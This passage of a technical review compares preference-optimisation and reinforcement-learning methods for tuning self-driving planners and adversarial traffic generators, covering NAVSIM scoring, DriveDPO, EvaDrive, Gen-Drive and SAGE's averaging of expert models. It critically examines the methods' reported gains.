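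Yu and colleagues therefore train the model to produce rule-following trajectories more readily. For each scene, they generate two guided samples and prefer the one that follows the rules better. They approximate trajectory probabilities by generating new samples from the tuned and reference models and measuring how far these lie from the preferred and rejected trajectories. The loss falls as the tuned model's samples move closer to the preferred trajectory than to the rejected one, relative to the reference model's samples.

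| Rules | Model | Off road | Vehicle collisions | Rule violation | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collisions, stay on road | Before | 2.12% | 0.20% | 52.4 | 2.1 |
| | After | 1.73% | 0.03% | 43.5 | 2.1 |
| The same, plus target speed | Before | 2.14% | 0.19% | 152.1 | 3.4 |
| | After | 1.75% | 0.03% | 138.0 | 3.8 |

Lower is better in every column. With two rules, control improved, while discomfort (an average of acceleration and jerk) did not change. With the target speed added, control still improved, but discomfort rose by about 12%. The ranking is based only on the rules, so the pairs don't train the model to keep the ride smooth. A trajectory that accelerates hard to reach the target speed can be ranked above a smoother one.

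Yu and colleagues measure realism by discomfort, which is much narrower than Waymo's measure, and they did not test a reward-based method. They describe the new layer that supplies the model with the applicable rules in two ways, as part of the earlier model and as an addition to MuDi-Pro, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from DPO.

### Tuning only the choice of trajectory

*RIFT* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) controls driving style through the reward. It starts from Pluto, a planner trained on recorded traffic to propose many candidate trajectories and give each a confidence score. In the CARLA simulator, Pluto drives the cars most likely to interact with the ego vehicle, and simple rules control the others. RIFT trains only the part of Pluto that scores the candidates. The rest of the network is frozen and still generates the trajectories, which should keep each one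 plausible.

For each decision, RIFT scores all the candidates and compares them with one another, as GRPO does. Ordinary GRPO samples its group, so it seldom learns from improbable candidates, whereas RIFT includes every candidate once. In the simple model with one adjustable number per trajectory, the first update for each candidate therefore depends only on its advantage. A good but rare manoeuvre gets the same update as an equally good common one, which should help to prevent the collapse onto one behaviour described earlier.

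RIFT also drops the KL penalty, because the behaviour a developer wants may be far from the recorded traffic. It instead adds a second limit to PPO's clipped objective to prevent very large penalties for bad candidates whose probability has risen sharply.

Chen and colleagues applied several methods to the same part of Pluto, though not DPO. The results are averages over three random seeds.

| Training | Collisions per km | Route progress |
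|---|---|---|
| None | 5.06 | 564 |
| Supervised | 6.33 | 780 |
| PPO | 6.89 | 684 |
| REINFORCE | 6.98 | 814 |
| GRPO | 7.24 | 893 |
| RIFT | 6.83 | 995 |
| RIFT with PPO's usual clipping | 2.03 | 655 |
| RIFT with an aggressive reward | 8.41 | 1,054 |

Among the methods with the normal reward, RIFT made the most progress. Its collision rate is similar to most other tuned versions', given that the rates typically vary by 2 to 4 between seeds. The trade-off between progress and collisions is clearer in the last two rows. With PPO's usual clipping, RIFT had less than a third as many collisions but covered a third less of its route. The aggressive reward increased progress by 6% and collisions by 23%, and raised the off-road rate from 0.36 to 0.91.

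Cars tuned with RIFT also blocked the ego vehicle less often. A rule-based ego was blocked in 23% of tests when the untuned Pluto model drove the other cars and in none after RIFT tuning, which makes the simulator more useful for judging the ego's own driving.

RIFT's claim to greater realism is weaker. Chen and colleagues check how closely speeds and accelerations follow a bell curve, and how far speeds lie from CARLA's target speed. Real traffic need not follow a bell curve, since cars at junctions are often either stationary or moving at a steady speed. The second measure favours fast driving, so it cannot show whether driving became less realistic as progress improved. The aggressive version has the best result on it (3.89, against 4.46 for normal RIFT and 5.92 for the cautious version with PPO's clipping).

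Another limitation is that the reward scores each point on a candidate trajectory without simulating how other road users would react. An assertive merge might be scored as a collision even though the car behind would slow down. *ForSim* (2026) addresses this by simulating the scene one step at a time, with other road users responding, so that a candidate's score depends on the interaction it would cause. Each candidate then needs its own simulation, which takes more computation than scoring fixed points.

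## Preference pairs and rewards in training self-driving planners

The planner that steers the ego vehicle can also learn from preference pairs or scores. Its goals are safety, progress, comfort and human-likeness, and these conflict too. A car that never pulls out at a junction is safe and smooth but makes no progress, and hurrying leaves less room for error.

### How NAVSIM scores a plan

Most recent work on tuning planners reports results on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded driving. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), the benchmark has about 103,000 training frames and 12,000 test frames, all from scenes where a planner cannot simply extrapolate its past motion. The planner receives camera images, and often laser-scanner (lidar) data, and proposes a path for the next four seconds. A simulated controller then follows that path while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The planner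 cannot revise its path as the scene unfolds (*S2Planner*, 2026).

The benchmark's predictive driver model (PDM) score combines five sub-scores between 0 and 1:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C)/12.

Jiao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *EvaDrive*, define the sub-scores as follows:

- NC, no at-fault collision, is 0 if the ego causes a collision with another road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object.
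- DAC, drivable area compliance, is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area.
- EP, ego progress, compares the distance covered with that of PDM-Closed, a safe rule-based planner.
- TTC, time to collision, is 0 if the ego is ever less than a second from a collision at its current speed and heading.
- C, comfort, is 0 if acceleration, jerk or turning exceeds fixed limits, such as 4.05 m/s² for braking.

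The multiplied terms work like SAGE's feasibility test, and the averaged terms can be traded off against each other. A safe, smooth plan that makes no progress scores 7/12, or 0.58. A plan that cuts across a traffic island, like trajectory D, scores 0 however fast or smooth it is. None of the terms measures how human-like a plan is.

Papers usually multiply the average score by 100. Recorded human drivers score 94.8, and PDM-Closed, which receives the exact positions of all road users, scores 89.1. *S2Planner* warns against calculating a planner's overall score from its average sub-scores. If a planner causes a collision in one scene and leaves the road in another, its NC and DAC both average 0.5 across the two scenes. Calculating from these averages could give a nonzero overall score, even though the planner scores 0 in both scenes.

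### Rejecting trajectories that look human but are unsafe

*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a planner that assigns a probability to each of 8,192 fixed trajectories, obtained by clustering recorded human driving. With a fixed list, the planner can compute each trajectory's probability exactly. The KL-penalised optimum is also easy to calculate, because the constant Z is a sum of only 8,192 terms.

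Before any preference training, Shang and colleagues therefore calculate a target distribution directly and train the planner to match it:

target(τ) ∝ similarity(τ)^0.1 × PDM score(τ).

Similarity is higher for trajectories closer to the human driver's. The target has the same form as the KL-penalised optimum, with human-likeness as the prior and the logarithm of the PDM score as the reward. A trajectory that leaves the road has a PDM score of zero, so its reward is minus infinity and the target gives it zero probability.

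The planner trained on both parts of the target, human-likeness and the PDM score, did best. It scored 88.8, compared with 87.2 for training on the PDM score alone and 82.5 for human-likeness alone. Adding human-likeness therefore improved the result even though the score does not measure it. Training on the PDM score alone gave the most progress but more collisions and close calls.

The preference stage draws 1,024 trajectories from the current planner and forms one pair from them. The preferred trajectory is the one with the highest target probability, and the naive choice for the rejected trajectory is the one with the lowest. Shang and colleagues also tried rejecting an unsafe trajectory (PDM score below 0.3) that lies as close as possible to either the preferred trajectory or the human driver's.

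| Rejected trajectory | No at-fault collision | Stays on road | Progress | Time to collision | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 |
| Lowest target probability | 98.4 | 97.5 | 83.5 | 94.6 | 89.3 |
| Unsafe, closest to the preferred | 98.1 | 98.2 | 84.3 | 94.2 | 89.7 |
| Unsafe, closest to the human's | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 | 94.8 | 90.0 |

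Using human-like but unsafe trajectories as the rejected examples in preference pairs scores 0.7 points higher than the naive choice. The paper's text gives this advantage as 1.2 points, which is actually the gain over no preference training.

The worst of 1,024 trajectories is usually wrong in several ways, and the planner would seldom have chosen it, so lowering its probability changes little. The planner might well choose a path that stays close to the human driver's but clips the road edge. Naive pairs also reduced progress slightly, from 84.0 to 83.5, whereas the closer pairs did not.

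Close pairs may be more prone to the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues described. Shang and colleagues keep training on the target distribution during the preference stage and add an explicit KL penalty, both of which should limit this effect.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* that strict pairs leave most candidates unused. Their planner, EMPlan, uses Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which labels each trajectory good or bad on its own, so it needs no pairs. Only the quarter of candidates closest to the human's path receive labels, so EMPlan, like DriveDPO, concentrates on human-like mistakes. EMPlan's score rose from 88.3 to 89.6, but its training also included a loss on the reward itself. There was no version that used only that loss, so it is unknown how much the preference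 labels contributed.

### A rejected trajectory for each objective

Zhao, Ban and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive End-to-End Planning with Time-Invariant Spatial Alignment*, choose rejected trajectories by the type of failure. Their planner builds a path one move at a time, from 128 levels of acceleration and 64 of yaw rate. For each scene, they sample 128 paths and prefer the five with the best overall scores. They then look for up to four paths to reject:

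- one that collides but stays on the road;
- one that leaves the road but does not collide;
- one that is safe but makes no progress;
- one that stays on the road without colliding but comes too close to a collision.

This method prefers the same five paths in every comparison, so it avoids the contradictory labels that arise from ranking trajectories separately by each goal. The path without progress also counters the tendency of best-against-worst pairs to teach a planner mainly to avoid danger.

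The published loss separates the objectives less than the method's description suggests. It averages the log-ratios of all the preferred paths, subtracts the average for all the rejected paths and puts the result into a single logistic function. If the planner has learned to avoid collisions but still follows too closely, this loss cannot give more weight to following distance, whereas a separate DPO loss for each pair could.

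Preference training raised the planner's score from 86.8 to 89.8. Zhao and colleagues also trained a version with ordinary single-pair DPO, which scored about 0.2 points lower at equivalent stages on their training curves. Ordinary DPO therefore accounts for roughly 2.8 points of the 3.0-point gain.

A difference of 0.2 is weak evidence that objective-specific pairs help. In *SimVTA*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained versions of another NAVSIM planner with three random seeds each and found a standard deviation of about 0.1. If Zhao and colleagues' planner varies as much, two training runs that differ only in their seed would score at least 0.2 apart about 15% of the time. The gap persists along the training curve, but successive points on one curve are not independent tests. If DriveDPO's scores vary by a similar amount, its gain of 0.7 over naive pairs is very unlikely to be due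 to the seed alone.

Even if the 0.2-point difference is real, it may not come from separating the objectives, because the multi-objective version learns from up to nine paths per scene and the single-pair version from two. A fairer comparison would use nine paths in both versions, choosing the rejected ones by overall score in one and by type of failure in the other.

### When no formula measures quality

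The PDM score does not distinguish a car that waits considerately for a pedestrian from one that hesitates for no reason. In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) get preferences for such cases from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. They give it recent camera images, the ego's speed and route, and twelve overhead pictures, each showing a different path from a pretrained MotionLM. Gemini describes the scene, identifies hazards and then chooses the best path. Pairing this path with each of the others gives eleven preference pairs.

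They tested the method on Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset, in which people rated three possible paths per scene from 0 to 10. A planner's path receives a score based on the rated paths it resembles. The table also shows the planner's average distance in metres from the highest-rated path.

| Training | Rater score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained MotionLM | 7.29 | 3.11 |
| Gemini's pairs only | 7.44 | 3.79 |
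| Imitation of the top-rated path | 7.84 | 3.08 |
| Imitation and human-labelled pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 |
| Imitation and Gemini's pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 |

Preference training works much better here alongside imitation than in place of it. Training on Gemini's preference pairs alone raised the rater score slightly but moved the paths further from the one people preferred, perhaps because DPO controls only the relative probability of the sampled paths.

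Gemini's labels are only slightly better than chance when judged by the raters' scores. On the raters' ten-point scale, its chosen paths average 7.30 and MotionLM's twelve paths average 7.08, so a chosen path typically scores about 0.23 higher than a rejected one. Training on these pairs still improved a planner that already scored 7.84. Many weak comparisons may together provide a useful signal, but the validation set has only 479 scenes, so part of the improvement could be due to chance.

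Human labels gave three pairs per scene and Gemini's gave eleven, so the comparison changes both the source of the labels and the number of pairs. The human-labelled pairs also gave the smaller distance, so these results do not establish that Gemini is a better judge than people.

Preference labels can instead be used to train a reward model, which then provides scores for reinforcement learning. An early example is *Gen-Drive* by Huang, Weng and colleagues (2024), which uses a diffusion model to generate future motion for the ego vehicle and surrounding traffic. They compared 50 pairs of generated futures in each of 5,000 scenes. Simple checks settled the pairs in which one plan obviously failed, and GPT-4o judged the rest. They trained the reward model on these labels with the Bradley–Terry loss, then tuned the generator with a clipped policy gradient similar to PPO's.

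The test used another benchmark, nuPlan, where the planner can revise its plan every second but other vehicles still follow their recorded movements. With one plan per decision, tuning on the learned reward raised the score from 0.826 to 0.863, while tuning on a PDM-based reward raised it to 0.855. The learned reward led to more progress but slightly worse collision avoidance than the PDM-based reward.

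Tuning for 2,000 steps instead of 1,000 made the planner worse. When it chose the best of sixteen generated plans, its score was 0.851 before tuning, 0.875 after 1,000 steps and 0.812 after 2,000. Huang and colleagues suggest that the planner had begun to exploit errors in the reward model. The score after 500 steps was 0.844, below the starting point, so the results fluctuate enough to cast doubt on the learned reward's 0.008 advantage.

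VL-DPO trains directly on its labels, whereas Gen-Drive's reward model can also score new plans throughout training and help choose among plans while the car is driving.

### EvaDrive's case against a single score

Jiao and colleagues argue that planners should not combine their goals into one reward, because a weighted sum hides the trade-offs between safety, comfort and efficiency and can make different driving styles look equally good. In EvaDrive, a second network therefore predicts a separate score for each goal. The planner proposes 64 paths, finds those on the Pareto front and uses a sample of them to guide another round of proposals.

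However, Jiao and colleagues still train EvaDrive with ordinary scalarisation, calculating the gradient from a weighted sum of the goals' predicted rewards. The Pareto front affects only which paths guide the next round.

EvaDrive's PDM score also varies with the weights, from 93.5 with conservative weights to 94.2 with equal weights and 94.9 with aggressive weights, which favour progress. The headline result of 94.9 therefore depends partly on choosing weights that suit the metric.

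When Jiao and colleagues let the model learn the weights, its score fell to 87.2. The model shifted weight from the harder safety goals to goals that were easier to improve. By contrast, Girgis and colleagues' learned multipliers rise for any rule that the planner breaks too often.

The comparison between reward types is also inconclusive. Jiao and colleagues report scores of 91.7 for PPO with a single reward and 93.5 with separate rewards. But in another of their tables, a version with separate rewards and no extra rounds of proposals also scored 91.7, so the improvement may come from those rounds. In a further test, the full system scored 93.1 with one round and 94.9 with two.

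### Planners tuned with GRPO

Two early planners tuned with reinforcement learning, AlphaDrive and AutoVLA, appeared in 2025. AlphaDrive applied GRPO to a vision-language model. On NAVSIM, Jing and colleagues list scores of 89.1 for AutoVLA and 90.8 for ReCogDrive, another planner tuned with GRPO.

Jing and colleagues' own experiments show most clearly what GRPO contributes, because they tested the same planner with and without it. They started from Epona, a model that predicts future camera images as well as the ego's path. For each scene, they sampled 32 paths and scored them with

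reward = NC × DAC × (10·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C)/17.

This is the PDM score with double the weight on progress. An additional imitation loss kept the planner close to a frozen copy of its original path generator.

| Training | No at-fault collision | Stays on road | Progress | Time to collision | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 97.8 | 95.0 | 80.3 | 93.9 | 86.2 |
| GRPO | 97.1 | 96.7 | 83.6 | 96.0 | 89.1 |
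| GRPO and matching video | 98.0 | 97.2 | 86.7 | 97.0 | 91.3 |

GRPO improved progress, road-keeping and time to collision, but at-fault collisions became slightly more common. The heavier weight on progress may be responsible.

The last row adds another training task. Recorded video shows only what the camera saw along the human driver's path, so Jing and colleagues used a simulator to render what it would have seen along the planner's best sampled paths. The planner also learned to predict these images. Training on a fixed set of videos from the original planner gave a score of 90.4, while rendering new ones as the planner changed gave 91.3. Fresh samples therefore help with video targets, as they do with preference pairs. The video task contributes about 2.2 points of SimVTA's 5.1-point gain, so GRPO does not account for all of it.

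GRPO succeeded here, but in Girgis and colleagues' work on NAVSIM-v2, training directly on the overall score lowered it. The starting planners may explain the difference, since Epona already stayed on the road in 95% of scenes and Girgis and colleagues' planner did so in only 79%. If every sampled path in a scene leaves the road, they all score zero and GRPO gets no training signal from that scene. Jing and colleagues' imitation loss may also have helped.

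*EponaX* (2026) brings human-likeness into the reward itself. Its GRPO reward is

(5p + 2c)/7 × exp(−d),

where p is progress, c is comfort and d is the distance from the human's path. An otherwise perfect plan at d = 0.5 keeps 61% of its reward. As long as p and c cannot be negative, this product avoids the loophole in Wang and colleagues' traffic reward, where a colliding vehicle scored higher the further it had strayed. It still penalises good plans that differ from the one the human happened to choose.

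Keeping the fine-tuned planner close to the original seems to help keep training stable. In *AutoDrive-P³* (2026), a GRPO-tuned planner got steadily worse and eventually collapsed when training omitted the KL penalty. RIFT trained successfully without that penalty, but its trajectory generator was frozen.

### Why the leaderboard does not identify the better method

Gains on the same planner are more informative than final scores, though they too include other changes.

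| Planner | Tuning | Before | After | Inputs and candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveDPO | DPO with human-like, unsafe rejections | 88.8 | 90.0 | Cameras and lidar, 8,192 fixed paths |
| Zhao and colleagues | DPO with a rejection per objective | 86.8 | 89.8 | Cameras and lidar, path built move by move |
| EMPlan | Unpaired preferences and reward loss | 88.3 | 89.6 | Cameras, 256 adjustable paths |
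| SimVTA without video | GRPO and imitation loss | 86.2 | 89.1 | Camera images, path refined from noise |

DPO and GRPO gave almost the same improvement, 3.0 and 2.9 points, to planners that started at similar levels. The planners that started higher gained less. DriveDPO had already trained its planner on the PDM score before the preference stage, which left less room for improvement. None of these projects trained the same planner with both DPO and GRPO, and the table gives no good reason to prefer either.

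The choice of image network can easily affect a planner's score more than the training method does. Jiao and colleagues list DriveSuprim, a planner that learns to choose among candidate paths, with three image networks. It scores 89.9 with the small ResNet-34, 92.1 with V2-99 and 93.5 with the large ViT-L. That 3.6-point range is larger than any gain in the table above. DriveDPO uses ResNet-34 and EMPlan uses V2-99, so comparing their final scores is little help in judging preference pairs against unpaired labels.

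Planners also differ in how many paths they generate. *DriveFine* (2026) marks some rows in its results table as the best of six samples and others as results from planners trained on scores with reinforcement learning. A planner that generates six paths and keeps the best has an advantage over one that generates only one.

Some published table rows are unreliable. Jiao and colleagues' table lists TrajHF, a GRPO-tuned planner, at 94.0 with ResNet-34, but its five sub-scores are identical to those of DriveSuprim with ViT-L, which scores 93.5. A copying error is much more likely than a coincidence, although two planners could in principle share all five averages and still have different overall scores. Jiao and colleagues use TrajHF as their example of GRPO with a single reward, so this row can't support a comparison between GRPO and EvaDrive.

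### What open-loop scoring hides

A NAVSIM planner decides only once, so small errors have little time to compound and the planner never has to recover from them. *BLUE* (2026) identifies compounding errors and long-term interaction as the main things the benchmark leaves out. Other vehicles do not react to the ego vehicle, so it is also unclear whether a real driver would have made room for a merge.

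EvaDrive's results differ widely between the two kinds of test. On NAVSIM, its PDM score of 94.9 is marginally higher than the human drivers' 94.8. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, it finishes only 40% of routes in time and without a traffic violation, and DriveDPO finishes 31%. Bench2Drive differs from NAVSIM in more than being closed-loop, because CARLA's streets are simulated and its hazards staged, but EvaDrive clearly does not drive as well as people do, despite outscoring them on NAVSIM.

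The problem is worse when the benchmark's formula also supplies the training signal. Shang and colleagues use the PDM score both to label pairs and to measure success, and acknowledge that it can't capture every risk. A planner tuned on it may improve the measures it includes at the expense of others. NAVSIM-v2 makes some of these losses visible. According to *SimWAM* (2026), its extended score adds driving direction and traffic-light compliance as multipliers, and includes lane keeping and further comfort measures in the average. SimVTA raised this score from 85.0 to 88.2, but its reward left out traffic-light compliance, which fell from 99.7 to 99.0, and extended comfort, which fell from 67.6 to 60.0.

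The newer version, NAVSIM-v2, also addresses part of the open-loop problem. Girgis and colleagues explain that other vehicles respond to the ego vehicle according to the intelligent driver model, and that a second stage starts the planner from displaced positions to imitate the effect of earlier errors. But Jing and colleagues ran their NAVSIM-v2 test in a single stage with traffic that does not react, so two NAVSIM-v2 results may come from quite different tests.

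Open-loop scores still contain useful information. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) tested five planners that receive exact scene data instead of sensor data, and they ranked in the same order on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. A random ordering would match one time in 120. Pluto, the planner that RIFT later tuned, came first on both. However, the planners were quite different from one another, and the top two were only 0.37 points apart on NAVSIM. The matching order does not show that gaining another point by tuning on the PDM score itself will improve results on Bench2Drive.

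To test that, developers would need to run a planner in closed loop before and after tuning. Neither DriveDPO nor EvaDrive reports a Bench2Drive result for its untuned version. SimVTA averaged 38.8 on HUGSIM, another closed-loop benchmark, against 35.7 for the next-best planner, but Jing and colleagues did not test the original Epona there. Gen-Drive reports scores from before and after tuning, though the surrounding traffic in its tests follows recordings. Crash rates from both stages are also available for the planners hardened with ADV-0.

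## Changing the balance between goals after training

Standard DPO and reward-based fine-tuning normally need a new training run for each balance between danger and realism. SAGE trains two models and averages their parameters to get models with other balances.

### How SAGE mixes two experts

SAGE's adversarial expert (weights of 0.9/0.1) and realism expert (0.1/0.9) start from the same pretrained DenseTNT. Nie and colleagues then calculate every parameter of a mixed model as

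θ(λ) = (1 − λ) · θ_real + λ · θ_adv.

If a parameter is 0.2 in the realism expert and 0.6 in the adversarial expert, it is 0.5 in the mixed model when λ is 0.75. The mixed model is no larger or slower than either expert. SAGE also uses the user's weights to choose among the model's candidate trajectories, so changing those weights affects both the mixed model and the choice of trajectory.

Averaging weights works well for networks that share a starting point. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, fine-tuned 72 versions of CLIP, an image model, and tested them on ImageNet, a standard recognition benchmark. The best version had an accuracy of 80.4%, and the average of all 72 reached 80.0%. A selective average, which added a version only if accuracy on held-out images didn't fall, reached 81.0%. Versions fine-tuned from the same model often end up in the same low-error region,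 so their average lies there too. A high learning rate can move a version into a different region, and including that version can make the average less accurate.

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to conflicting goals. They trained one expert per reward, mostly with PPO or variants of REINFORCE, so the technique does not depend on DPO. They also trained models directly on weighted sums of the rewards. For summarising text, the averaged and directly trained models gave similar trade-offs, with averaging slightly worse on one dataset and slightly better on another. In a walking task, one expert was trained to maximise a simulated humanoid's speed, and the other was also penalised for large movements. A model trained directly with half that penalty did slightly better than the averaged models.

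### When a straight line between models works

Two networks are linearly mode connected if error does not rise along the straight line between their parameters. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) measures this with the error barrier, which is the highest error along the line minus the average error of the two networks. *Model Merging* (2026) applies the same idea to the loss.

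With several goals, Rame and colleagues set a stricter condition, that each of the mixed model's rewards must be at least the weighted average of the experts' rewards. This is still a modest standard, because a developer could get that average without mixing parameters by picking one expert at random for each scene. SAGE's published results allow a rough check of the condition. The last column averages the results of the two extreme settings, which is what a random choice between them would give.

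| Ego | Collisions, realism only | Collisions, equal weights | Collisions, danger only | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed | 16.3% | 50.4% | 76.2% | 46.2% |
| Trained policy | 11.2% | 13.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| IDM | 13.9% | 21.0% | 33.5% | 23.7% |
| Rule-based expert | 4.9% | 11.1% | 19.8% | 12.4% |

Against the replayed ego, equal weights cause slightly more collisions than a random choice, with a much lower behavioural penalty (0.48 versus 0.88) and a slightly lower adversarial reward (2.52 versus 2.59). Against egos that react, equal weights cause fewer collisions than a random choice, but the behaviour is still more realistic. Against the trained policy, raising the weight setting from 0 to 0.5 adds only 2.5 percentage points to the collision rate, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds nearly 15.

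### An exact result for a simple case

Nie and colleagues prove that averaging can be exactly right under strong assumptions. Suppose the average score for each goal, plotted against the model's parameters, forms a round quadratic hill, and both hills are equally steep. The best model for a user who puts weight μ on danger and 1 − μ on realism then lies on the line between the two peaks, a fraction μ of the way from the realism peak to the danger peak. An expert with weight b on danger lies a fraction b of the way along, and the opposite expert a fraction 1 − b. The mixed model matches the user's ideal when

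λ = (μ + b − 1)/(2b − 1).

With b = 0.9 and a user weight of 0.7, the mixing coefficient is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The coefficient stays between 0 and 1 for user weights from 1 − b to b, which is 0.1 to 0.9 in this case. Outside that range, the nearer expert is the best available model, and its loss grows with the square of the distance from the range. For a user who cares only about danger, the adversarial expert's loss is 1% of the loss of a model at the realism peak.

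In the paper's formula, a larger b widens the range of user weights for which averaging is exact, although the paper's discussion of this result says the range narrows. The range runs from 0.4 to 0.6 when b is 0.6, and from 0.1 to 0.9 when b is 0.9. When b is 1, it covers every user weight, so the theorem gives no reason to train the experts on mixed goals.

Training each expert on a mix of the goals can help when a reward falls faster in some directions than in others. *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two parameters, x and y. The first goal's reward peaks at (1, 1) and falls equally fast in both directions. The second's peaks at (3, −1) and falls four times as steeply along y as along x. With equal weights on the goals, the best point is (2, −0.6), but averaging the two peaks gives (2, 0). Two experts trained with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, each favouring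 a different goal, average to (2, −0.58), very close to the best point. SAGE's weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give (2, −0.28), about halfway between (2, 0) and the best point.

Lowering b makes the experts more alike, and if they are too alike, the user has little control. Xie and colleagues choose b from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 after short trial runs. For two goals, their method of calculating the mixing coefficients reduces to SAGE's formula.

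The assumption of equal steepness is also doubtful, since danger and realism have different scales. If each reward falls off equally in all directions from its peak, but danger is four times as steep as realism, the right coefficient for a user weight of 0.7 is about 0.90 instead of 0.75. Averaging can still reach the ideal model, but the formula gives the wrong mixture.

The average score may not have a finite peak. In the earlier model with one adjustable number per trajectory, it keeps rising as the best trajectory's number grows. Nie and colleagues accept that neural networks' rewards are not concave overall and assume only that they are concave near the fine-tuned models.

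They also prove a bound for scores that are concave but not quadratic, but it is too loose to show that averaging helps. In the equal-steepness case with equal user weights, averaging loses nothing, yet the bound allows a loss as large as that from using either expert alone.

### Averaging experts that learned from pairs

The theorem assumes that each expert maximises an average score, but HGPO trains the experts mainly on rankings. The worked example shows why this difference could matter.

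If both experts in the model with one number per trajectory reach their KL-penalised optimum, each trajectory's number is its score divided by β, plus a term for the reference model. Scores change linearly with the weights, so averaging the two experts' numbers gives exactly the optimum for the intermediate weights. For a user weight of 0.7, λ is again 0.75. With equal weights and β = 0.5, the mixed model gives A, B and C their correct probabilities of 0.24, 0.65 and 0.11.

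Suppose the experts learn from pairs. The adversarial expert ranks the feasible trajectories A, B, C, and the realism expert ranks them C, B, A. B wins one pair and loses one in each ranking, so its score doesn't change. A's score rises in one expert as much as it falls in the other, and so does C's. If both experts train equally long, an equal mixture gives each trajectory a probability of one third, and no other mixture puts B first. Pooling the pairs from two rankings had the same effect.

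A real network shares its parameters across scenes and may behave differently. SAGE also makes its final choice by scoring the candidates directly, so if B is among them, SAGE will pick it at equal weights even when the mixed model doesn't favour it.

### Mixing outputs instead of parameters

Nie and colleagues also tested keeping the experts separate and combining their predictions, either by averaging their trajectories or by averaging their scores for possible end points. Mixing the parameters gave more realistic results than either method at every level of danger.

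Both alternatives have disadvantages, however. If one expert keeps its lane and the other crosses into the next, the average of their trajectories may follow the lane marking. The end-point version takes the highest-scoring end point and completes the trajectory with the pretrained model's decoder, so it discards whatever the experts' own decoders learned. As described, it also omits SAGE's final step of choosing among candidates. A stronger alternative would take half the candidates from each expert and apply that final step to all of them, but the experiments do not include it.

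The theoretical argument for mixing parameters, which adapts an analysis by Wortsman and colleagues, compares the curvature of the loss along the line between the experts with the average squared difference between their trajectories. Mixing parameters is better than mixing trajectories when the curvature is larger. Curvature alone is not enough to show this, though Nie and colleagues present curved reward plots as proof. If trajectories changed linearly with the parameters, the loss would still be curved, but the two quantities would be equal and both methods would give identical trajectories.

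Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether combining models' predictions works better than averaging their parameters. In image captioning, Rame and colleagues found that combining predictions did better, though it doubled the computation needed to run the model. Wortsman and colleagues found that combining predictions was usually slightly better on ImageNet, while averaging parameters was better on unfamiliar kinds of images. Xie and colleagues tested language models on three pairs of goals. The table shows the hypervolume, a measure of the whole trade-off curve, where higher is better.

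| Method | Helpful and harmless | Helpful and humorous | Faithful and preferred summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged single-goal experts | 1.06 | 1.12 | 0.61 |
| Mixed predictions | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.62 |
| Averaged mixed-goal experts | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.12 |
| One model with the desired scores in its prompt | 0.45 | 0.66 | 1.23 |

The first two rows are almost equal, which suggests that the choice of experts matters more than whether a developer mixes parameters or predictions. But the third method also moves its mixed models further from their starting point, which may account for some of its gain.

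### Separately trained models and the final choice

The most relevant comparison is with models trained directly at intermediate weights, and Nie and colleagues trained three of these. The heading over their results lists weights of 1 for danger and 0 for realism, which appear to apply to the final choice among candidates.

| Model | Weights in final choice | Collisions | Adversarial reward | Behavioural penalty | Kinematic penalty |
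|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 0.3/0.7 | 1/0 | 50.7% | 2.59 | 0.44 | 2.07 |
| Trained at 0.5/0.5 | 1/0 | 58.0% | 3.05 | 0.55 | 2.17 |
| Trained at 0.7/0.3 | 1/0 | 66.7% | 3.51 | 0.79 | 2.40 |
| SAGE at equal weights | 0.5/0.5 | 50.4% | 2.52 | 0.48 | 2.06 |
| SAGE at its most aggressive | 1/0 | 76.2% | 4.12 | 1.43 | 2.48 |

SAGE at equal weights roughly matches the model trained at 0.3/0.7, so two experts can evidently reproduce the behaviour of at least one model that would otherwise need its own training run. The test is not exact, because the two rows use different weights in the final choice. The natural comparison for SAGE at equal weights is the model trained at 0.5/0.5, which causes more collisions. That could be because averaging produces a milder model, or because the final choice for the trained model is based only on danger.

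The final choice among candidates can have a large effect by itself. If the candidates include A, B and C, a user can get any of them by adjusting the weights used to choose, without changing the model. In the ADV-0 experiments, choosing the most damaging candidate raised the crash rate far more than tuning did.

SAGE's training also affects the collision rate. If the final choice in the fixed-weight rows considered only danger, it was made the same way as in SAGE's most aggressive setting, which presumably uses the 0.9/0.1 expert unmixed. In that case, the final choice cannot explain why the collision rate across these four models rises from 50.7% to 76.2% as the training weight on danger rises from 0.3 to 0.9. The published tables don't isolate the effect of averaging, because they contain no mixed model with the same final choice. Comparing SAGE's most aggressive setting with CAT and the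 other generators doesn't test averaging either, if that setting is a single expert.

A developer could separate the effects by varying λ while holding the weights in the final choice constant, then varying those weights while holding λ constant. Both tests would need only the two existing experts.

### Going beyond the experts

A user may want an adversary more aggressive than either expert. In the formula for λ, a user weight of 1 gives λ = 1.125, which suggests a small step beyond the adversarial expert. In the quadratic case, this would be exactly at the danger peak.

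In practice, Nie and colleagues found that models quickly became unstable when λ left the range from 0 to 1. They had more success with preference vectors, which record how far each expert's parameters moved from the reference model's:

Δ_adv = θ_adv − θ_ref and Δ_real = θ_real − θ_ref.

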